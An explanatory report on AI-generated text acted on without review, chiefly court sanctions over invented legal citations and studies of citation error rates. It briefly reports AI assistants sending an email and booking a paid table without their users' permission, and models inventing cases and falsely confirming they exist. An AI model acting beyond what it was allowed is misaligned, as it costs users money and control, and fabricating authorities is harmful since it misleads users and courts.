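# AI-generated text acted on without human review: court filings, messages and payments

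## How AI-generated text becomes a filing, a message or a payment

Since 2023, people have put text written by AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude into court papers, emails and official reports without reading it first. Newer AI tools can send an email or make a purchase themselves, sometimes without asking. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 over a brief that Claude had written. A law clerk had found invented quotations in the draft, and the lawyer told Claude to correct them. The lawyer then filed the second version without review, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

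Such inventions are usually called hallucinations, meaning false content that an AI model presents as fact. A hallucination on a lawyer's screen harms nobody before execution, the step at which text takes effect because a person or program files, sends or publishes it, or makes a payment based on it.

### The path from prompt to discovery

Every case follows roughly the same path. Somebody types a prompt and the tool returns an output. A person may then review the output. For a court paper, this review is a cite-check, in which the reviewer looks up each authority to confirm that it exists and supports the point. A named person approves the text (sign-off), and the filing, message or payment then goes through (execution). Afterward, someone may notice the error or the unwanted act (discovery).

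The Louisiana brief went through the early steps twice. The clerk's review of the first output worked, but the lawyer filed a different text that nobody had reviewed. In another federal case, *Lafontant v. Coolidge* (2025), the lawyer who signed a brief told the court that he had reviewed the first draft but not the final one. A review covers only the version the reviewer read, and a chatbot can produce a new version in seconds.

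In both cases a person chose to file. These were unreviewed acts, in which a person executes AI output without checking it. This requires only a chatbot and copy-and-paste. An unauthorised act is one that an AI agent carries out without its user's permission. An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools such as email, a browser or a wallet to carry out a task. *EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an opinion piece by the head of an organisation that works on AI governance, gives two examples of unauthorised acts from press reports. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said that her AI assistant, Instinct, had sent an email on her behalf without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked the same assistant to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and he ended up with a $200 cancellation fee.

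A false statement did not cause the problem in either example, and Stanton herself called the email innocuous. A fact-check would not have helped her or Yeh. They needed a permission prompt, which is a request from the agent for approval before it takes a particular step. A prompt would not have helped the Louisiana lawyer, because he wanted to file the brief and would have approved it. Both kinds of failure can occur together, as when an agent sends an unapproved email containing an invented fact, but the remedy for one does little about the other.

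"Unauthorised" here means without the user's permission, but an agent that has that permission may still lack someone else's, such as a bank's. Vogel reports that in October 2026 large financial institutions said personal agents were operating inside customers' online accounts. The head of JPMorgan Chase said the bank would not let unvetted outside agents in, and the White House adviser David Sacks answered that customers had shared their data willingly.

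A company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers gives it a standing permission, one approval that covers all later messages of the same kind. The company approves the system without planning to review each answer, and the chatbot does what it was set up to do. When an answer turns out wrong, there may be no employee who skipped a required check. The argument is then about whether the company should have deployed the chatbot on those terms and who should bear the cost of the mistake.

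### What a signature certifies

For court papers, sign-off had a legal meaning long before chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11* reproduces, at least one lawyer of record must sign every pleading, motion or other paper. A self-represented litigant, a party who appears without a lawyer, must sign personally. Whoever presents the paper thereby certifies that:

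- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay;
- existing law supports its legal contentions, or there is a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law;
- its factual contentions have evidence behind them, or are marked as likely to have it after further investigation;
- its denials of fact rest on the evidence or on a reasonable lack of information.

The signer certifies all this to the best of their knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". For AI-generated text, the inquiry requirement is the most important part of the certification. The Louisiana lawyer had believed that Claude's corrected version was accurate, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), but he had made no inquiry to support that belief. A lawyer who files a paper, or later argues from it in court, makes the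 same certification even if someone else signed it. Except in exceptional circumstances, the court must also hold a law firm jointly responsible for a violation by one of its lawyers.

Rule 11 does not expressly require that cited cases exist. It covers contentions, and a contention can be correct even when the case cited for it is invented. Judges have interpreted the rule to address this, and the Louisiana court treated reading the authorities as the minimum it requires. Others want an explicit requirement. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rule so that a signer represents that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A day later Patricia Barksdale, a federal judge in Florida, asked for the same addition to Rule 11, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*. Agenda materials for the federal advisory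 committee's October meeting recommended against an AI-specific certification, on the ground that courts already have the tools they need, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit has gone furthest in requiring human review of filings. From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing there certifies that a human has independently verified that the authorities exist, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that each authority supports the proposition it is cited for. This applies whether or not AI helped with the filing (Baker Botts, *Every Cite, Every Time*, 2026).

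Hardly anyone in this debate claims that a signer may skip the check, but people disagree about whether spelling out the duty adds anything. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the signature means. That could be a reason for plainer wording, or equally a reason to expect that busy lawyers will sign the plainer wording without thinking too.

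In England the equivalent duty comes from professional conduct rules and court decisions. Barristers may not knowingly or recklessly mislead the court, or draft a contention that they do not consider properly arguable. Solicitors remain accountable for work others do for them. The main ruling on AI is the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which concerned lawyers who had cited non-existent cases to the courts. It held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them professionally. This duty applies earlier than Rule 11 does, because it covers advice to clients as well as court papers. It also binds lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as they would be responsible for a trainee's work.

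In England too, a judge had told the barrister at an earlier hearing in the same case that she was professionally responsible for the pleading because she had put her name on it. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, published a consultation paper that took a similar approach. *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) suggested that a document needs no further AI rule if it bears the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the exception would be witness statements for trial, for which lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI.

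### What a citation consists of

A legal citation gives the name of a case and where to find it. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) takes this US example from a dataset of court opinions: In re Bernal, 207 F.3d 595 (9th Cir. 2000). Here, 207 is the volume, F.3d is the series of law reports (the third series of the Federal Reporter), 595 is the first page, and the parenthesis gives the court and year. Courts often add another parenthesis stating the holding, which is the point of law the cited court decided. English judgments since the early 2000s have a neutral citation, which does not depend on a printed volume. It consists of a year, a code for the court, a serial number and often an abbreviation for the division.

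A lawyer who cites a case claims that it exists under the reference given, that any quoted words appear in it, and that it supports the point. Each of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. A fabricated citation refers to an authority that does not exist, or combines the name of one case with the reference of another. The barrister in *Ayinde* cited a housing decision called El Gendi v Camden, number 2435 of the High Court's 2020 judgments. The High Court found no case of that name, and the number belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates. Checking only that the number existed would not have revealed the error.

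Readers cannot tell whether a citation is genuine just by looking at it, because every part follows a fixed pattern. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, told the news agency AFP that this uniform format makes fakes easy to generate. He added that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether a citation is real is to check it. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee also warns that invented material can pass unnoticed unless someone checks every authority.

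Lawyers also miss similar errors made by people. In June 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit published a notice reminding lawyers to verify their filings. The notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B) of the appellate rules, which covers bankruptcy appeals, apparently instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which covers attorney discipline. A large law firm used the wrong rule in its analysis and another judge repeated it, according to the National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026), and the error was still on the court's website more than two years later. There is no evidence that AI was involved.

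The prose around a citation sometimes hints that AI wrote the passage. In *Ayinde*, the judges noted a formulaic style and the American spelling "emphasized", which the barrister did not use in her letters. But they already knew the cases were fictitious, and such clues help show who wrote a passage, not whether the cases it cites exist. Looking up the cases is the reliable test, and it is easy. The judges pointed out that the barrister could have searched the National Archives' website or gone to a law library.

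### Who can catch an error, and who can undo it

A court filing has the most suspicious readers. The opposing side has every reason to look for weak points, and the judge has to rule on the document. Some time usually passes before a ruling, and until then the filer can take the paper back. Rule 11 encourages this: an opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the other side, and may not file it if the filer withdraws or corrects the paper within 21 days. (A judge who acts on the court's own initiative does not have to offer that interval.)

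Withdrawal still depends on somebody admitting the problem. The legal team in *Ayinde* wrote to the council that it could correct the citations before the next hearing, but never did. Withdrawal also does not recover the time that others have already spent. The council's solicitor had searched for the five cases and brought in a barrister to help.

The recipient of a message is often its only outside reader. A customer or colleague has little reason to doubt the message, has no duty to verify it, and cannot tell from the text whether the supposed sender ever saw it. The sender can send a correction, but by then the recipient has read the original and may have acted on it. Disclosures are worse because the harm comes from the information being known, which a correction cannot change. Vogel contrasts an intimate disclosure, which cannot be taken back, with a mistaken purchase, which may be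 refundable.

Whether a mistaken payment can be reversed depends on how it was made. A user who paid by card can complain to the merchant and the card company, and may lose only a fee like Yeh's. A transfer on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no bank administers, is final once the network confirms it. The sender has no one to ask for a reversal and gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. The user may be the only person able to catch the mistake before the transfer goes through.

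Safeguards after execution are strongest for filings, where mistakes are also easiest to reverse, and almost absent for blockchain transfers, which cannot be reversed. For messages and transfers, protection against mistakes depends almost entirely on a check before execution, which an agent skips when it acts without asking.

### How cases come to light

In *Ayinde*, the solicitor for the opposing council wrote in February 2025 that he could not find five of the cited cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. In a Louisiana case, the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations while considering a motion to exclude evidence, The Straits Times reports. Occasionally someone on the same side finds the false citations. The barrister in *Ayinde* had also cited non-existent cases in a second matter, and the colleague who stood in for her at the hearing pointed them out. A US judge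 who suspects a false citation typically issues an order to show cause, which requires a party to explain why the court should not penalise it and creates a public record.

Unauthorised acts have no such forum, and Stanton's email became known because she talked about it. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving AI agents since July 2025. Half took 70 days or more to surface, and a security control detected only 11.

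Fake citations can go unrecorded if nobody raises them in court. In *Ayinde*, the council had already housed the claimant and the claim was over by the time a judge first heard argument about the fake cases. The citations came before the court through the council's application for its costs. If the council had not applied, the five fake cases would probably have remained unnoticed in a closed file. Fake citations can also escape notice when a lawsuit settles early or an opponent cannot afford to look up every authority. Charlotin limits his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, to matters in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and states that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. According to Demir, the database listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, of which 933 involved a real authority cited for a proposition it does not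 support.

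## How language models invent legal authorities, and how often

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Based on the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The chatbot adds one of the more likely fragments to the text and repeats the process. It writes a whole brief this way, including the citations, and doesn't look anything up unless the developer has connected the model to a search tool.

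### Why prediction yields cases that do not exist

Suppose a model is drafting a brief against an airline and has just stated a rule of law. In legal writing, a citation usually follows such a statement, so the most likely continuation is a case name. A surname, "v." and an airline's name would fit the subject. The rest of the citation comes next, from the volume number to the year. Each part has many plausible values, and the text can continue with any of them.

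A language model usually cites a famous decision correctly because the name and reference appear together so often in its training text that the correct digits are by far the most probable. A little-known decision may appear there a few times or never. The model still produces digits to fit the citation format, but many combinations are about equally likely, and whichever one it selects will look like a real reference. It can get the name wrong in the same way, so the output may combine a real name with another case's number, or consist of a name and number that never existed.

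The best-known invented case is Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly a 2018 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Lawyers in New York relied on it in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first high-profile case of this kind, and a judge sanctioned them in June 2023. A real 2008 case, Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings, is unrelated, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The lawyers had also submitted a full opinion for the invented case, and that opinion cited other fake cases. When the judge attached it to his ruling, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of US case law, at first loaded its text and linked its citations as if it were a real decision. They removed the text within days.

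A model could reply that it has no authority for a point, but models rarely do. Demir summarises an explanation by Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), who argue that training and testing reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests get models that guess instead of answering "I don't know". A lawyer is better off with a gap in a draft, which means an extra lookup, than with a wrong citation, which can lead to a sanction.

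In October 2026, Demir tested whether language models choose a legal holding when the correct one is missing. Each of the 5,314 items contained an excerpt from a US court opinion that cited a case, and the model had to choose that case's holding from a list. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six general-purpose language models still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of those items. The models ran at low reasoning settings and only had to pick an option, so the percentages do not apply to drafting a brief.

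More training in reasoning may not help. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that such training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer. That result comes from general tests, not legal citations, but it is a reason to doubt that a more capable model will necessarily be more cautious.

### Why asking the chatbot again is no check

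When a user asks a model whether a case it cited is real, the model generates a likely reply from the same training that produced the citation, so a "yes" is not independent evidence. Asking for the text of the case is no better, because a model can generate a judicial opinion as easily as a citation. Asking for corrections is also unreliable, as the Louisiana lawyer found with Claude.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and found that GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors without search tools and 84% with search tools. A chatbot that can search may therefore find a case it would otherwise have got wrong, but the user still has to open the decision to verify it.

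### Five kinds of false citation

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in court cases into five types.

- A non-existent citation corresponds to no case at all. In Sims v. Souily-Lefave, a federal case in Nevada, a self-represented plaintiff cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case.
- A mismatched case name joins the name of one case to the reference of another. In Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive, the plaintiff's lawyer cited Tinch v. Video Industrial Services with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob.
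- A wrong page reference leads to the right case but to a page that does not support the point. A brief in Gametek v. Zynga cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision, Benson, for something on page 68. A person made that mistake, years before lawyers had chatbots.
- A misquotation places words in quotation marks that the cited decision does not contain. In Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software, the plaintiff attributed to the Supreme Court's Chambers v. NASCO a sentence about courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct. The sentence is not in the decision.
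- A misrepresented holding attaches a real case to a proposition that it does not support. In Jakes v. Youngblood, a defence lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision, Blackwell v. Eskin, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the exact content and origin of a defamatory statement. The decision does not address that question.

A reader can catch the first two types by looking up the reference and comparing the names. To catch the other three, the reader has to open the decision and, for a misrepresented holding, understand it. One citation can contain several errors. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis plans to label suspected inventions in its database using four categories. These match the Princeton types, except that they leave out the wrong page reference.

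Courts differ on what counts as a fabricated citation. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, a federal magistrate judge in New York counted a citation as fabricated only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not at the reference given and had nothing to do with the point it was cited for. He excluded citations that were correct except for the case name. He also excluded real cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer had completely misstated, though he called such citations "grossly misleading", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026). A count of fabricated citations therefore depends heavily on the definition the counter uses.

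### Error rates across eight ChatGPT models

Court records cannot show how often a model invents a citation, because nobody counts the correct ones. Liu and colleagues therefore generated documents with eight models and checked every case citation. They took filings in which AI hallucinations had been found and wrote prompts that could have produced them. One prompt gave a plaintiff's financial circumstances and asked for an objection to a recommendation that she pay court fees, with relevant cases cited. Each model received the same 92 prompts. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and each had been the default for free ChatGPT users, so self-represented litigants probably used them.

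The documents contained more than 8,000 citations. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free nonprofit database, and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand (p = 0.001).

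The fall from GPT-3.5 is large and hard to dispute, but the later rise is less certain. GPT-4o's 1.23% is the lowest of eight readings and may partly reflect luck, so comparing a later model with it tends to exaggerate the rise. The prompts also came from filings that had already gone wrong, and such filings may call for harder citations than ordinary legal work. Still, the figures contradict the common expectation that each new model would invent fewer cases than the last.

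Newer models also put more citations in each document and draw on less familiar cases. Other courts had cited the median case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. An obscure case is harder to check, because fewer lawyers recognise it and free databases are less likely to hold it. Obscurity alone does not explain the error rates, because GPT-4o drew on the widest range of cases and still had the lowest rate. Something else must have changed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause.

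Their experiment goes only as far as GPT-5.1 and gives no rate for later OpenAI models, including the GPT-6 family, or for any version of Claude or Gemini. It also doesn't count wrong page references, misquotations or misrepresented holdings, so every figure is a minimum for false citations in general.

Much higher figures from an older study still circulate. Lou and Shin note that in 2024 Dahl and colleagues reported hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Meta's Llama 2. These rates are percentages of the models' answers to questions about federal court cases. Both models are now several generations old, and the rates are not comparable with the Princeton percentages, which measure something different.

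### What the rates mean for one brief

One invented case is enough to get a brief's author into trouble, so even a rate of 1.23% matters. If each citation has a chance p of being invented, independent of the others, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one invention is 1 − (1 − p)^20. At 1.23%, this is 1 − 0.9877^20, or about 22%.

| Model | Share of citations invented or misnamed | Average number in a brief with 20 citations | Chance of at least one |
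|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% | 5 | over 99% |
| Best GPT-4o release, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

The chance that a brief contains an invented citation depends as much on its length as on the model. At GPT-4o's rate, a brief with 100 citations has a 71% chance of containing at least one, nearly as high as the chance for a 20-citation brief from GPT-5.1. Federal appeals briefs can be far longer, and the longest in the Princeton collection had more than 1,000 citations.

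The calculation assumes that inventions are independent of each other, which is probably not true of real briefs. A subject with plenty of well-known case law gives a model many references it can reproduce correctly, while an unusual question may lead to several inventions in a row. Suppose that half of all briefs contained no inventions and the other half contained them at twice GPT-5.1's average rate. The average would still be 6.57%, but the chance that a 20-citation brief contained an invention would be about 47% instead of 74%. With clustering, fewer briefs contain fake cases but those that do contain more of them, so a reader who finds one has reason to suspect the other citations.

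### Legal research tools that search first

Companies that sell legal research have tried to stop models from inventing authorities by using retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The program first searches a collection of cases and statutes, then passes what it finds to a language model along with the user's question. The model writes an answer from those documents. Because the names and references are in the text it receives, the model can copy them and has less need to generate them from memory.

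This leaves at least two ways to fail. The search may return the wrong documents, or the model may misstate the right ones. Extra material can make things worse when the search falls short. Lou and Shin cite work by Joren and colleagues in which leading models often gave false answers when the material was insufficient, and became more confident as they received more of it.

A real source on the right topic can also be the wrong authority. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of somebody who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the federal appellate rules sets 30 days for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cited the first rule would give the wrong deadline, and checking that the rule exists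 and concerns appeals would not catch the error.

The main test of commercial tools is *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limits their freedom to pick an analysis afterwards that makes the tools look better or worse. Demir reports that they found hallucinations on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some of the tools as hallucination-free.

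Those higher percentages are not directly comparable with GPT-5.1's 6.57%. Magesh and colleagues counted queries, and a single answer may contain many statements and citations. They also counted answers that were incorrect or relied on a source that did not support them, whereas the Princeton figure covers only missing and misnamed cases. A research tool could therefore score 17% without inventing any cases. The products have also changed since then. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025, so the published rates may no longer hold.

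Charlotin's database offers weaker evidence in favour of specialised tools. According to The Straits Times, most of the lawyers and litigants in it had used mainstream chatbots, above all ChatGPT, and the data suggest that specialised tools are more reliable but can still invent authorities. However, the database does not show how many filings people prepared with each kind of tool, so ChatGPT could lead the list partly because more people use it.

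An April 2026 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, *United States v. Farris*, provides an example of an error from a specialised tool. The court had appointed Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer, to appeal a drug offender's sentence. A staff member uploaded case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours, and he prepared the reply brief in the same way. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the first brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

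The authorities that the judges questioned were all real, but three quotations attributed to them were fake. One was attributed to the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and two to earlier Sixth Circuit decisions. The judges could not find the same or similar words in any relevant authority, which made a simple mix-up of sources unlikely. The brief also misrepresented both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in United States v. Washington, when the court had upheld it. In United States v. Anthony, the court did set aside an increase, but over how to count participants, which was irrelevant to Howe's client. The brief quoted the case as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, but the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor.

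Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not properly checked the draft. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse him, because the quotations were still false and the arguments misleading. It removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Catching the false quotations required reading the decisions, since a quick search for the case names would have shown only that the cases existed.

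The second ruling, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, arose from a defamation suit between a video-game journalist and an online content creator. The defendant's lawyer cited A.M. v. City of New York, 2022 WL 17543173, on a point about fee motions, but no such case exists. The lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases and had not confirmed them before filing. On 2 October 2026 Judge Margo Brodie, in Brooklyn, held that he had violated Rule 11. She imposed no penalty because she found no clear error in a magistrate judge's earlier decision to give him only a warning, according to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026).

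Demir identifies the tool as one of Westlaw's and reports that the lawyer admitted taking legal propositions from it without confirming them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig does not name the tool in its account. Neither account shows that Westlaw's tool invented the case. The "WL" in the citation does not show this either, because any chatbot can imitate a Westlaw number. *Farris* is therefore stronger evidence against specialised tools, but it concerns false quotations and misstated holdings, not invented cases.

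## Lawyers who signed filings without reading the authorities

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made invented citations notorious, passed up several chances to learn that the cases they cited did not exist. One had searched for a key case and could not find it.

### Six invented decisions in Mata

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit on lawsuits. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit.

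Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine", according to Judge Castel's sanctions ruling, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the time limit for suing, and the reply supported that position without citing a case. He then asked for case law, for specific holdings and for more cases, wording his prompts as if supporting cases existed, and got descriptions of decisions that did not exist. He put quotations from the output into the brief without having the full text of any of the decisions.

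Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for "flow" and grammar but did not look up any of the authorities. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions.

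LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming that he was on vacation. On 25 April he filed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, with copies or excerpts of eight of the nine decisions. ChatGPT had generated six of them. A lawyer who read them closely would have had reason to worry. The Varghese opinion refers to a claim over one man's death and then describes a suit by another man, whom an airline had refused to let board. The Petersen v. Iran Air opinion cites itself as precedent.

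Schwartz testified that he had looked for Varghese outside ChatGPT and could not find it. He explained away the result by assuming that ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere and that they might be unpublished or hard to get. Castel could not establish whether Schwartz searched before the March brief or only before the April affidavit.

He first admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had produced the cases, after the judge issued an order to show cause. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after Avianca's brief. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after that brief or after his April orders. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

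### The duty to read, and what reading catches

In January 2024 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, explained in Park v. Kim what Rule 11 requires of a lawyer who cites a case. Jae Lee was appealing the dismissal of a client's medical malpractice suit. She had trouble finding a relevant case and asked ChatGPT, which suggested a nonexistent decision, Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case*. Lee said she had used the service "for assistance in case identification", according to Legal Newsline's *ChatGPT's mistakes could cost N.Y. lawyer an $8K punishment* (2024).

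The judges held that lawyers must at least "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on, as quoted by internetcases. They reasoned from the text of Rule 11 that a fake opinion is neither existing law nor a ground for changing it. The court referred Lee to its Grievance Panel, which could start disciplinary proceedings. This was the thirteenth case of AI-invented citations that the law professor Eugene Volokh had seen in a year, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*.

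Using a chatbot to identify a case is harmless if the lawyer then reads the case. Reading it shows whether it supports the lawyer's argument, as well as whether it exists. In the Louisiana brief written with Claude, the plaintiff, who said he had tripped over a security cable in a Lowe's store, wanted to keep the jury from hearing about a $1.26 million award he had won in an earlier suit. The brief cited two appeals decisions for the rule that such awards are irrelevant. Edwards (2026), in *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, described opening one of them, *Tompkins v. Cyr*, and finding nothing about earlier awards. The words the brief quoted were not in the decision, and the page it cited dealt with sanctions.

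That mismatch led him to check the other citations. One quotation had "policy" instead of "purpose", and another had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". Others, including a sentence contrasting a plaintiff's body with a vehicle, did not appear in the cited decisions. All the decisions Edwards discussed were real. A person copying a sentence from a decision seldom swaps a noun, but a model generating the sentence from its training can easily do so. Such a change is easy to put down to carelessness because it may leave the legal point intact.

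The lawyer, Paul Wilkins, took responsibility and promised that "a human with a law degree" would make the final check in future. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Edwards praised his candour but held the clerk's earlier discovery against him, because it meant he knew the risks when he trusted Claude with the repair. Lowe's had asked the court to extend its inquiry to the whole firm, alleging a habit of misquotation, according to Mealey's' *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026). The plaintiff lost little, and Edwards still kept the dollar amount of the old award from the jury.

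### Flycatcher: the client loses the case

Steven Feldman's client fared much worse. Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that the Flycatcher companies had sued over trademarks. In June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the claims against it. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of the false citations in his brief. MacMull had nothing obvious to gain from exposing the errors.

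Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription. He asked MacMull to check a corrected version, but MacMull refused. Feldman also claimed to have told the court about the problem, but he had not, and MacMull then told the court himself. Of the 60 cases cited in the brief, 14 did not exist, and quotations attributed to some real cases were false.

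Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to show cause. His response compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and contrasted his conduct with that of the lawyers in *Mata*. It included a quotation attributed to the *Mata* ruling, but Failla traced the words to a law firm's web article. She warned him that he had to know how to verify a case without AI. Three weeks later, with a hearing on the first errors still pending, he submitted a reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast", another case that did not exist, and MacMull caught that error too. Feldman had meant a New York decision with a similar name, which he had cited correctly in an earlier letter.

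At the hearing in August 2025, Feldman said that he had found cases through Google, run some arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used Paxton AI as a citation checker, and finally run the brief "through AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He said the software introduced wrong citations during these checks and he mistook them for corrections. Failla found this account incoherent and did not believe it. She concluded that AI had generated the fake cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he had cited cases without reading them.

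In February 2026 Judge Failla struck out Affable's motion papers and entered default judgment, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. She had considered lesser sanctions but thought Feldman's repeated false citations after clear warnings made further misconduct likely. The amount of damages remained open. US law generally binds clients to what their lawyers do in court, so Affable's remaining remedy is presumably a malpractice claim against Feldman, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes.

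On 9 October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, and she cut the fee portion by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means, according to the National Law Review (2026). At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, the fees he requested work out to about 73 hours, including time spent on the fee application. Feldman argued that the work had been unnecessary, but Failla disagreed because courts depend on other lawyers to report false citations and MacMull's investigation had saved her considerable time.

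### Why a second AI pass is not an independent review

Three of these lawyers had an AI tool check or repair AI output, or said they had. Wilkins asked Claude to fix Claude's own errors. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and got the reply that it "does indeed exist". He first presented the exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him. He later said that he had asked only after the order to show cause, when he already suspected that the case was not real. Feldman described using several products in sequence.

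A second reviewer helps only if it can catch mistakes the first one missed. A different tool may avoid some of the first one's mistakes, but it still needs access to the text of the cited case. Feldman told MacMull that his tools did not verify Westlaw citations, yet he treated the lack of warnings from them as approval. Running the brief through more such tools would have added little.

By a rough calculation, Feldman's three rounds of review did much worse than three independent reviews by GPT-5 would have. Without search tools, GPT-5 missed 42% of the errors that Liu and colleagues planted. Three independent reviews at that rate would miss 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 7%. Even if all 60 cases in Feldman's first draft had been fake, only four or five would have survived on average, but the filed brief contained 14. His tools may have been much weaker than GPT-5, missed the same errors as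 one another, or added errors of their own, as he claimed. The reviews may also never have happened as he described them.

When a tool rewrites a text as well as checking it, a person needs to review its changes too. Wilkins never reviewed the changes Claude made. A program that only flags suspect citations does not create this problem, because the lawyer still has to make the corrections.

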